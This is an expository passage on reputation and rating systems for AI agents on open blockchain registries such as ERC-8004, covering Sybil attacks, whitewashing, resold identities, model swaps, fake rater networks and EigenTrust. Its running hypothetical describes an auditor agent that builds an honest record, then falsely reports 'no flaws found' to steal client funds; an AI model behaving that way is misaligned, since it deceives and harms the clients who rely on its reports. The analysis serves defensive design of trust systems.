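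Suppose an auditor gets 25 good reports, then switches to a cheaper model and gets five bad ones. Its score is still 0.81 without forgetting, but 0.56 with $\lambda = 0.9$.

Forgetting also limits how much evidence an agent can accumulate. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the weights of all past reports add up to at most 10, so even a perfect record can't raise the score above $11/12 \approx 0.92$. For the same reason, a long honest record gives less protection against manipulation. If an auditor has 900 good and 100 bad reports, spread evenly over time, 40 false good reports barely change its score of 0.90 without forgetting, but raise it from about 0.83 to almost the maximum with forgetting. A reader has to decide whether a sudden change of model or a burst of false reports is the bigger danger.

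### Discounting unreliable raters

Reports from raters with a poor reputation can also count for less. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, let $r_1$ and $s_1$ be the good and bad reports about the rater, and $r_2$ and $s_2$ what the rater reports about the auditor. The good part of its report then counts as

$$r' = \frac{2r_1r_2}{(s_1+2)(r_2+s_2+2)+2r_1},$$

and the bad part follows the same formula with $s_2$ in place of $r_2$ in the numerator. A single good report counts as 0.63 if the rater has five good reports and no bad ones, and as 0.29 if it has three of each. If nobody has reported on the rater, it counts as zero.

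The owner's forty new wallets would then have no effect, but neither would an honest client's first report. The owner can also have its wallets rate one another highly. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

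Another weakness is using the same reputation for doing work and for judging it. Klos and La Poutré consider these separate abilities, so they don't discount ratings by the rater's own reputation. A first-rate auditor may be a dishonest rater, especially of its competitors. Trust networks instead weight a rater by who vouches for it. A reader could also keep a separate record of each rater's accuracy, but without ground truth it can only compare the rater's reports with other reports.

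### Filters and the honest minority

Many systems discard reports that differ too much from the rest. *A Provenance-Aware Multi-Dimensional Reputation System for Online Rating Systems* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and Bertino, 2017) notes that most existing defences rely on the majority and remain vulnerable to unfair ratings.

One such filter works with the Beta score. It computes the overall score from all reports, then a beta curve for each rater from that rater's reports alone. If the overall score lies in the lowest or highest 1% of a rater's curve, the filter drops that rater. It then recomputes the score and repeats the test until it drops no one else.

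Suppose 12 honest clients have each hired a careless auditor five times and reported five failures. The auditor's owner has bribed three other clients to post five good reports each. The overall score is $16/77 \approx 0.21$. Based only on one bribed client's five good reports, there is a 1% chance that the auditor's true success rate is below 0.46. The overall score is below that threshold, so the filter drops the bribed raters and the score falls to 0.02.

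Now suppose the owner has bribed 12 raters and only three are honest. The score before filtering is $61/77 \approx 0.79$. The filter drops the three honest clients, because 0.79 is implausibly high given their experience, and the score rises to 0.98. The reader would have been better off without the filter, since 0.79 at least reflected some complaints. If the system also reduces the weight of raters it has filtered out, the honest clients' next reports will count for less.

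This can happen without bribery. Most clients of the code auditor see only a quick reply of "no flaws found" and post a good rating. One client pays for a second audit, learns that the first missed a serious flaw and posts a 0. Its report is the outlier, although it's the only one based on a check of the work. A reader should look at the evidence before discarding such a report, because a client that names the faulty line of code and the input that triggers the flaw can prove its claim even if everyone else disagrees.

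### Language-model agents that rate one another

Some recent designs have language-model agents do the rating. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, describe a system in which a core agent assigns tasks to a team whose members mark one another's answers. An answer's score is a weighted average of its marks, and the weight of rater $j$ with reputation $r_j$ is

$$\varphi_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

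Reputations run from 0 to 1, so the most trusted rater counts at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as the least trusted. Three raters with reputations of 0.1 each together outweigh one with 0.9. This mild discounting would offer little protection against a group of liars.

Every agent starts with a reputation $r$ of 0.5. Each answer receives a score $w$ from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent's reputation rises by $0.1\,w(1-r)$. Otherwise it falls by $0.1\,wr$. As printed, the second formula leaves an agent's reputation unchanged when its answer scores 0. Lou and colleagues write that worse answers should lower reputation more, so the formula is probably a mistake.

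To choose agents, the core agent combines reputation and cost with a bonus for agents it has rarely used:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of assignments so far and $n_i$ is how many went to agent $i$. After 100 assignments, the bonus is about 0.4 for an agent that got 50 of them and 2.1 for one that got two. This gives an agent with an unfairly bad score another chance. On an open protocol, however, it would also reward an owner for registering the same agent under a new name.

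Lou and colleagues tested DRF on teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-R1 and prompted to answer with low, medium or high ability. Across 30 programming problems, the reputations of high-ability agents rose and those of low-ability agents fell. The researchers then compared DRF with other systems on two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved when it could draw on 18 agents.

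| System | Programming (HumanEval) | Logic puzzles (BigBench) |
|---|---|---|
| DRF | 92.9 | 70.5 |
| DyLAN, whose agents also rate one another | 88.3 | 66.2 |
| Reflexion, whose agents criticize and revise answers | 86.5 | 60.3 |

DRF was also ahead with 6 and 12 agents, though by as little as 1.5 points over DyLAN on the puzzles. Lou and colleagues report averages without margins of error. The results suggest that agents can identify weak peers by reading their answers, without seeing the correct ones. But the "malicious" agents in these tests only gave bad answers. All agents used the same marking instructions, which told them to be strict, so none lied about a competitor. No owner could add more raters, either. The raters also had a program or a solved puzzle to examine, whereas "no flaws found" gives a rater almost nothing to mark.

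## Cheap, abandoned and resold identities

Capping each rater's influence and discounting strangers assume that different names belong to different parties. On an open protocol, a name is only a key, and its owner can create another for free. The owner can also abandon a name with a bad record, sell one with a good record, or keep a name while changing the software behind it.

### Why one party can appear as many

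*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes entities, the computers in a network, from identities, the names they use. A client that wants a second opinion needs to hear from two separate entities, but it sees only identities. Douceur argues that the client can find out whether two identities belong to separate entities only by asking a trusted agency, testing them itself, or relying on other identities to vouch for them.

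A test has to require something that one entity couldn't do alone. The client could send every auditor a different puzzle that takes the weakest honest computer ten minutes, and accept only the auditors that answer in time. But an owner with 50 times as much computing power can answer for 50 identities. If the client tests the auditors one after another, a single computer can pass every test, because it is free again after each puzzle. The client would have to test everyone at once, which isn't feasible on a registry where new agents arrive every day.

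Vouching by other identities can also be exploited. If the client accepts any auditor that five accepted identities vouch for, an owner that gets five identities accepted can have them vouch for as many more as it likes. Trust networks are designed to limit the effect of such vouching, but they need some honest identities to start from.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. The authority may be easy to overlook. For example, a system that recognizes computers by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification by an authority or stated the problem without solving it. It also objected that somebody must ensure that each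 entity gets only one certificate, and that Douceur doesn't explain how.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Names that are easy to get also allow **whitewashing**, in which an agent abandons an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. eBay kept users' feedback attached when they changed their names, but *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) pointed out that a user could still escape it by registering again with a new email address.

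Friedman and Resnick study this with a repeated game. In each round, the players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves, and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

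If names are permanent, the players can cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. Nobody then gains by misbehaving, and the average payoff is 1. This no longer works if new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this deters everyone from cheating, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation, and in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

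A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with probability $q$. In a large population without mistakes, an established player can expect $1+\alpha q$ per round and a newcomer $1-2(1-\alpha)q$, so an established name is worth $(2-\alpha)q$ more. Cheating gains a player 1 now but costs it this difference in the next round, if it is still there. It therefore doesn't pay as long as

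$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q \ge 1.$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round ($\alpha = 0.1$), $q$ must be at least 0.585. Newcomers can expect to lose about 0.05 in their first round, while established players gain about 1.06. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha) \approx 0.947$.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. When a new eBay seller accepts a lower price, the buyer gains the money the seller loses. If a newcomer can get only small jobs, both sides lose the benefit of larger ones, so Friedman and Resnick consider this less efficient than a lower price.

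### What a new name should cost an auditor

One round of dues is enough in the game because everyone learns of cheating immediately, but a flaw that an audit missed takes longer to surface.

The auditor from the earlier example earns 4 dollars from a careful audit and saves another 6 if it skips the work. Suppose it can skip 20 audits before its name becomes worthless. It saves 120 dollars, so a new name must cost at least that much to deter this. If there is a 10% chance that the owner will leave the market and never need another name, the cost must be $120/0.9 \approx 133$ dollars. An honest newcomer must also pay this and needs 34 careful audits to earn it back. If flaws take five times as long to surface, a new name must cost five times as much.

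The auditor also has to pay early, because it can change its name before it has paid the full amount. A discount of 3 dollars on a newcomer's first 45 audits adds up to 135 dollars, which seems to be enough, but an auditor that skipped all its work and changed its name every 20 audits would pay only 60 dollars under each name. It would earn 7 dollars per audit, compared with 4 for an honest auditor with an established name.

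### Building a record in order to cheat

An agent may also work honestly for a long time and then cheat once, on a job worth more than its name. Let $\pi$ be its profit per honest job and $\delta$ the present value of a dollar earned one job later, allowing for the chance that the business ends before then. If the agent can't come back under another name, cheating pays when its one-time gain $G$ satisfies

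$$G > \frac{\delta\,\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

With a profit of 4 dollars per audit and $\delta = 0.99$, future business is worth 396 dollars, which is more than enough to deter an auditor from cheating to save 6 dollars on one job if it is sure to be caught. But an auditor that finds a flaw that would let it steal 20,000 dollars from the program can report "no flaws found" and take the money. Honesty would be worthwhile only if the auditor expected a profit of about 202 dollars on every future audit.

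If the auditor can buy a new name for 133 dollars and start again, it loses 133 dollars instead of 396. The penalty is the smaller of the two amounts. It is zero if names are free and nobody distrusts newcomers.

Building the record costs the thief nothing, since it profits from every honest audit. Its good ratings may all be accurate, but they predict its behavior only when there is little to steal.

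A client can protect itself by giving the auditor less to steal than the auditor stands to lose, but this may not work if other clients do the same. If 50 clients each expose 300 dollars, each is below the 396-dollar limit, but the auditor can take 15,000 dollars in total. Software can serve all 50 in one afternoon, while a human auditor would need weeks.

An owner that plans to shut down has no future business to lose by cheating. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players don't know when they will leave. They also mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers stay honest until the end because they can sell their names when they retire.

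### What ratings predict after a sale

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, makes such sales easy. Its first draft mentioned transferable identities only as a possible future direction, but the deployed registry issues identities as standard ERC-721 NFTs, and the ratings stay with the token when it is sold.

An honest buyer of token 512 might pay up to 133 dollars to avoid the dues, but a buyer planning to steal 20,000 dollars could easily outbid the honest one. The ratings describe the previous owner's work, but they remain useful if the new owner keeps the same software and wants to protect the name, perhaps to resell it. A client that doesn't know whether either is true should treat the auditor as a newcomer.

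Token transfers are public, so a reader could ignore all ratings made before an agent's latest transfer. However, some transfers are innocent. Xiong and colleagues found platforms that register agents in bulk and then pass the tokens to their users. An owner can also sell an agent without transferring its token, by handing over the private key or selling the company that holds it.

A proposed extension would hide more sales from anyone who watches only the registry. *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) describes a way to bind an agent to another token, such as a character from a collection. Whoever buys the character gets control of the agent, but the agent's own ownership record does not change, so a reader would have to follow both tokens to see the sale.

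Names can also change hands because their owners forget to renew them. ERC-8107, a draft Ethereum standard, identifies agents by their names in the Ethereum Name Service, which people register for a limited time. Whoever registers an expired name inherits the trust that others placed in it. The draft recommends that attestations for high-stakes uses expire within 90 days, and that readers check whether someone has registered the name again. These measures limit the damage, but raters have to keep renewing their attestations.

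*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* is stricter and blocks all transfers, so that a successor can't buy a reputation it didn't earn. This also prevents an honest owner from transferring the identity when it sells its business. A dishonest owner can still sell the private key, although the buyer can never be sure that the seller didn't keep a copy.

### What ratings predict after a change of software

An owner can keep the token and replace everything behind it. One developer noted on the Ethereum forum that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the underlying language model in an agent's signature. A new system prompt or a missing tool can change an agent's behavior as much as a new model can.

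Suppose an auditor has ninety good reports and no bad ones, for a Beta score of 0.99. A client thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner has since changed the model, and would give an unknown model a score of 0.50. The client's estimate should be $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.50 \approx 0.89$. More good reports from before the possible change would barely raise this estimate, which can't exceed 0.90 even with a perfect old record.

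Some ratings lose more of their value than others when an agent changes. An agent's ability to find flaws depends mostly on its model, prompt and tools, while its refund habits probably depend more on its owner. A record that separates skill from conduct would remain more useful after an update than a single score. Old ratings can also be too low if the owner has replaced a poor model with a better one.

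### Copies under different names

Copying software is nearly free, so one owner can run the same auditor under many names. One copy's ratings are good evidence about the others as long as they share the same model, prompt and tools, but copies are of little use as second opinions.

If three careful auditors from the earlier example make their mistakes independently and all report "no flaws found", the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.04%. If they are identical copies that miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 4%, the same as after one report. Douceur worried about this failure of redundancy, which can happen even when every copy does its best.

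A dishonest owner can also run many copies of an agent, advertise the ones with clean records and abandon the rest. A careless auditor has a 2.8% chance of completing ten jobs without a bad report ($0.7^{10}$), so an owner with 100 careless copies can expect about three clean records. If the owner's only competitor is one careful auditor with a 74% chance of a clean record ($0.97^{10}$), about a fifth of the clean records will belong to the careful auditor. The client that was 96% confident after ten clean jobs had assumed that careful and careless names were equally common.

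### Remedies without an identity authority

A smart contract can charge an entry fee without identifying the payer. The fee makes dues explicit, and means that both whitewashing and extra copies cost money. At 133 dollars per name, registering the 100 careless auditors would cost 13,300 dollars.

Entry fees are hard to set because a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheaters can exclude poor participants. Friedman and Resnick consider a game in which money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and returning under a new name. A poor player stays out because it expects to gain only 10 from the whole game. Giving the fees back to participants would reduce the burden, but on an open protocol an owner with a tenth of all names would get back a tenth of every fee it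 paid.

Fees are even harder to apply to raters. A one-dollar fee per rater would make the forty false ratings in the earlier example cost 40 dollars, but an honest client gains nothing from posting a review and may not post one if it has to pay.

A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest agents. At 5% interest, locking up 133 dollars costs less than 7 dollars a year. An owner with many names must fund all the deposits at once, whereas it could reuse one computer for many puzzles. The contract has to hold the money long enough for missed flaws to surface, or a cheat can withdraw it and leave. Somebody must also decide whether the auditor was at fault. Friedman and Resnick assume that a central authority would do this, and prefer fees for that reason. Juries of other participants could decide instead, but they have problems of their own.

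The registry could start a new record for every software version. A full reset would make honest owners rebuild their reputation each time they fixed a bug, which might discourage them from fixing it. A reader could instead keep a tenth of the old evidence. The auditor with ninety good reports would then start its new version at 0.91 instead of 0.99. After five bad reports it would drop to 0.63, compared with 0.94 if all the old reports still counted.

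When an owner announces a new version of an agent, the agent should lose only its good reports. Otherwise the owner could announce a new version whenever it wanted to remove bad ones. Owners can also change the model without announcing it. Hardware attestation can detect such a change only if the model runs on the attested machine.

### Remedies that bring back an authority

Proof of personhood limits each person to one identity, without necessarily revealing who that person is. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one virtual persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's requirement of testing everyone at once, with the human body as the scarce resource. People who can't attend get no persona, and the scheme depends on the organizers not handing out extra ones.

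Friedman and Resnick describe an intermediary that issues each person one permanent identifier per community. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. They compare the method to using an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a new identifier inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the identifier. The intermediary may still guess the match if the applicant uses the identifier immediately.

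A registry would do better to limit each person's influence as a rater than to limit people to one agent each, since one person can legitimately run fifty. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar cap per principal, the party behind the addresses. The owner's forty wallets would then count as one rater, unless the owner paid forty real people to lend their identities.

Binding an agent to a legal principal goes further, because it gives a cheated client someone to sue. ERC-8226, a draft discussed on the Ethereum forum, would let a verified principal give an agent authority with a time limit and a spending cap. Regulated tokens would check this authority before allowing the agent to transfer them. The protocol again depends on an authority to verify the principal's identity, and it excludes people who can't or don't want to identify themselves.

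*Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lighter proposal called DNSid, which would tie each agent to an existing domain name. The proposal comes from a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain registries. Domain names depend on ICANN, the hidden authority that Douceur warned about, and an owner can buy as many as it can afford. Even a verified company can get a fresh start by setting up another company, although this takes longer and costs more than making a new key.

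## What the ERC-8004 registries contained in 2026

The attacks described so far cost very little in theory. In a study released in June 2026 and revised in October, Xiong and colleagues examined what people had done on the registries. They collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two networks with much lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They also downloaded the linked files and recorded transaction fees and x402 payments.

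| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

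### Agents without a service

In May 2026, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live" in their abstract, but they counted only what the files declare. ASPERN, an analytics site, tried to contact agents' servers and had received answers from 683 of 2,579 by October 2026.

The three networks lacked working agents for different reasons. On Ethereum, most registrations were empty, and almost half of all agents came from batch transactions that registered up to 182 at once. On BSC, most files were valid but nearly identical. The description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. Base had the most variety, but even there only about 300 agents, or 1.4% of those with a usable description, claimed to work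 on security or risk.

An empty registration can be honest, since an owner may want to reserve an identity before the agent is ready. But owners who added a file later usually did so within a day, so most of the empty registrations will probably stay empty. Bulk registration can also be innocent. One account on Base, which Xiong and colleagues associate with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

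### Ratings without evidence

More than half of the agents on Base had ratings. Of these, 41% had no link to a registration file at the end of the study, and only 16% had a valid file that listed a service. Clients could hardly have found and hired most of the others through the registry.

Raters also provided almost no evidence. Many attached no readable file. Among the ratings that had one, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 98.7% on Base included neither a payment proof nor a link to a task.

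An honest client might forget to attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the raters on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of them may have paid a different agent from the one they rated, so at most 5.1% of ratings came from x402 customers of the rated agent. The other 95% lack evidence of an x402 payment but aren't necessarily fake, because a client could have paid by ordinary transfer or used a free service, and a monitor that tests whether an agent is online doesn't need to buy anything.

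Base has only 770 payment proofs, of which 669 contain a payment number that leads to a real transaction. All but one of these payments went to the same escrow contract, which holds a client's money until the work is done. The escrow then pays providers at addresses that never match the wallets declared in the registry, so a reader can confirm that someone paid, but not that the rated agent received the money.

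### Tracing raters to a shared funder

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but not the owner's second wallet. That wallet needs money for transaction fees, though, and the first payment into it is public. Xiong and colleagues used these payments to look for Sybil identities:

1. For each rater, they found the first address that had sent it the network's own currency.
2. They followed these payments back to their origin. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group.
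3. They treated the same address on different networks as one funder. If A first funded one rater on Ethereum and another on Base, the two are in the same group.
4. They excluded funders that were smart contracts, as these may serve many unrelated people.
5. They flagged the raters that shared a funder, removed their ratings and recalculated the agents' scores.

If an auditor's owner pays forty new wallets from its main one, this test flags all forty.

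| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.1% | 75.8% | 96.8% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other affected agents' scores | +7.0 | −10.3 | −9.0 |

On BSC and Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents with no score. The share is smaller on Ethereum because its unflagged raters, though a minority, wrote most of the ratings.

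The last row shows that the flagged ratings on BSC and Base lowered agents' scores, which is surprising because an owner that fakes ratings for its own agents should raise them. Some of these raters may have been attacking competitors. The low scores may also be unintentional, because the average mixes different scales. For example, one group of 957 ratings on Base, tagged "miner-vouch", are all 1s, apparently meaning "yes", which pull down any average of ratings out of 100.

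### How the flagged raters behaved

A shared funder is only circumstantial evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also examined what the groups did. One measure is how often the same rater returns to the same agent:

$$\text{repeat share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of rater–agent pairs}}{\text{number of ratings}}.$$

On Ethereum, nine raters with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents. The repeat share was 0.70, which implies 27 distinct rater-agent pairs, so every rater rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. 89% of the ratings gave the maximum score of 100. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern.

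On BSC, 20 raters with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on the network. They posted 6,295 ratings in a single day, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. These raters were almost certainly automated, but it's less clear that they were meant to deceive anyone, since a mediocre 70 is an odd choice for an owner promoting its own agents.

In the clearest case, on Base, an operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. The test would have missed this because it ignores funders that are smart contracts, but Xiong and colleagues identified the operator by tracing the funding transactions further. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Fifty-six of the wallets had also made the same number of transactions before the ratings.

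### What a shared funder doesn't prove

Suppose 100 strangers each open a wallet and withdraw their first ether from the same cryptocurrency exchange. If the exchange pays them all from one address, the wallets have the same first funder, and the test flags all 100. Excluding smart contracts doesn't solve this, because exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses. A platform that opens wallets for its users and sends each a little money for fees would create the same false link.

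Xiong and colleagues describe no filter for exchanges or such platforms in the main text or appendices. The appendices describe how selected groups behaved and which agents they rated, but don't estimate how many flagged raters were independent. It would be useful to run the same test on a random sample of ordinary wallets on Base. The 90.6% found among raters would be unremarkable if 85% of the sampled wallets shared a first funder with another wallet in the sample, but strong evidence of coordination if only 20% did.

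The uncertainty affects how to read some other results. On Ethereum, 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service had flagged ratings, compared with 9% of those without a link to a file. Among agents that had both a service and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by about 16 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers focus on the agents that clients are most likely to hire, but these are also the agents most likely to have real customers, who may be satisfied and may have bought their ether on an exchange.

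The same problem arises with payment proofs. On Base, the test flags 92.6% of ratings with a proof and 92.6% of ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues infer that a self-declared proof doesn't indicate whether a rating is genuine. They may be right, since an owner can pay itself. But if the test mostly detects a common source of money, it would also flag ratings from genuine customers who got their wallets from the same platform.

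The test can also miss coordinated raters if their owner funds each wallet from a different source or uses a contract, as the operator on Base did. Adding a filter for exchanges would avoid flagging their honest customers, but would also miss any owner who withdrew money from an exchange forty times. The flagged shares are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of fake raters. The evidence from individual groups is more convincing, and on BSC one such group wrote most of the ratings.

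### A single monitor on Ethereum

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) offers a more benign explanation for some of the concentration. Like *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), it covers only Ethereum. It follows the first 10,000 agents, all registered within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026, and describes their records about ten weeks later.

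These agents belonged to only 394 wallets, and ten wallets held 51% of them. Liu could retrieve and read registration files for just 72 agents (0.7%), whereas Xiong and colleagues found valid files for 29% of all agents on Ethereum. The results are compatible because Liu's sample consists of the first day's bulk registrations. Many later owners stored the file directly on the blockchain, where it can't go offline.

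Liu found 980 ratings from 197 raters. One address wrote 645 of them, covering 576 agents. Almost all of that address's ratings used tags for trust or liveness (whether an agent is online). Liu interprets this as the work of an automated monitor and explicitly doesn't judge whether any ratings are fraudulent.

Rating agents from a single address isn't a Sybil attack, because the ratings don't appear to come from several raters. A monitor's ratings can help a client who wants to know whether an agent responds, but they don't show that hundreds of agents have had customers.

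One record in Liu's data came from the rated agent's own owner, which the contract is supposed to prevent. The rater most likely acquired the agent after rating it, since Liu compared raters with those who owned the agents at the end of the period.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet if a client is to rely on it when some raters are dishonest:

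- **Commensurability:** the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- **Robustness:** a dishonest minority cannot move the score as far as it likes.
- **Groundedness:** each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry meets none of them. On Base, 764 ratings are above 100, and most of these are revenue amounts. A single extreme rating can shift an average by any amount, and hardly any ratings come with evidence.

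To test the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues measured the cost of a rating. The median transaction fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. One rating is enough to lift the median agent's average across a threshold of 90, so an attack can cost a single fee. On Base, the agents whose payments could be identified had received a median of $0.70, which is 259 times that fee, and a mean of $16.74.

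This ratio compares a fee with an agent's total earnings rather than with the extra income from a better score. The careless auditor from the earlier sections offers a more direct comparison. If a false rating brings the auditor one more job at 10 dollars, that job pays for about 180 ratings on Ethereum or 3,700 on Base. So the conclusion holds, although with a median income of 70 cents, most of these scores seem hardly worth manipulating. Automated monitors and experiments may account for more of the ratings than fraud does.

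The scores also don't seem to measure a stable property of the agents. Some owners declare that their agent is registered on several networks. Among the 159 of these agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Among the 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first comparison is somewhat limited because nearly all of the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare.

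None of the four conditions requires the rater to be able to judge the work, so a registry could meet them all and still mislead the auditor's clients.

### Can outside services do the scoring?

Xiong and colleagues report that in the ERC-8004 specification, the registry is a place to publish signals. Readers should select raters and tags, and outside services should turn the ratings into scores. The designers never presented the plain average of the ratings as a measure of trust.

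This division of labour makes sense because clients hiring a logo designer and clients hiring an auditor need different scores, and attackers would quickly learn to exploit a formula built into the contract. A developer who runs a separate registry for the CardZero wallet explained on the Ethereum forum that its contract computes no overall score. Each rating in that registry records the value of the job and a hash of the published rules the rater followed, so a reader can pick out ratings made under the same rules.

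The designers' reply deals with the first two conditions reasonably well. A scoring service can ignore revenue figures, convert scales that it recognizes and use a median, but it can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. If it accepts only ratings with a payment proof, it has 770 to use on Base, where 28,592 agents have ratings, and none on BSC. It also can't rely on services that rate the raters, because none existed yet. ASPERN offers to check agents, but it looks at who paid an agent, whether those payers came back and whether the agent's service responds, none of which requires ratings.

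Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend that the registry require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, in addition to the common scales, robust averages and caps described earlier. If this is impractical at first, they say the contract should at least label the ratings that have such evidence and count them separately. Labeling seems better even in the long run, because a strict requirement would exclude honest clients who paid in some other way, and an owner could still meet it by paying itself.

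They also want the cost of a rating to grow with its influence. A rater could put up a stake that it loses if someone successfully disputes the rating, or its ratings could be weighted by how much it has paid. Staking needs someone to decide disputes, and weighting by payment again rewards owners who pay themselves.

They suggest capping the combined influence of raters with the same funder as a default defence against Sybil identities. This would stop the 20 raters on BSC from dominating the network, but thousands of customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote. A reader could treat a shared funder as a reason to examine a group's behaviour more closely instead of automatically discounting its ratings.

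The simplest proposal is a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide the empty registrations. Another is to postpone transferring scores between networks until each network's scores are reliable. Otherwise, an agent's owner could build a reputation on a network where ratings cost a quarter of a cent and use it on Ethereum.

### Why later counts are higher

Jin and Chen counted 386,665 registered agents in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (June 2026), more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues had found in mid-May. Growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since new registrations on BSC, the largest of the three networks, had settled at around 1,000 a day. Xiong and colleagues left out the smaller networks that also host the registries, so a count that includes them will be higher.

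By October, ASPERN listed 941,317 registrations on unspecified networks. Only 203,619 had a readable registration file. Xiong and colleagues had found about 98,000 valid files in May. If the two counts use similar criteria, most of the registrations added since May are empty or broken. ASPERN's count of 703,467 owners is a count of addresses rather than people.

The number of ratings had grown almost fivefold, to 735,701, and 42% of them came from ten addresses. Of the 93,000 rated agents, 75,042 had ratings from only one address. A client considering one of these agents probably doesn't know that address and can't compare its ratings with another rater's.

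## Trust passed along a network of raters

Giving less weight to poorly rated raters works only if the raters' own ratings are reliable. The forty wallets that rate auditor 512 highly can also rate one another highly, so a reader has to check who rated the raters, and then who rated those. This chain of raters either loops back on itself or ends with someone the reader already trusts.

A trust network represents each agent as a point and each agent's opinion of another as an arrow between them. The agents' scores are computed together, so that each agent's score depends on the scores of those who trust it.

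### EigenTrust

The best-known method comes from file sharing, where users download files directly from one another and some of them upload fakes. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, start with each user's own experience. Let $s_{ij}$ be the number of good downloads that user $i$ has had from user $j$, minus the number of bad ones. The local trust of $i$ in $j$ is

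$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}.$$

If $i$ has had eight good downloads from one user and two from another, its local trust is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Each user's local trust values add up to 1, so an attacker can't give an accomplice an arbitrarily high rating from one wallet. The drawback is that a user with a terrible record gets the same zero as a stranger.

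The global score $t_k$ of user $k$ is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

$$t_k = \sum_j c_{jk}\,t_j.$$

This definition is circular, but a computer can solve it as a set of equations. It starts with equal scores, puts them into the right-hand side to get new scores, and repeats until they stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, this took fewer than ten rounds. One can also picture a walker who moves from user to user, choosing each next user with probability proportional to local trust. A user's score is the share of time the walker spends with that user.

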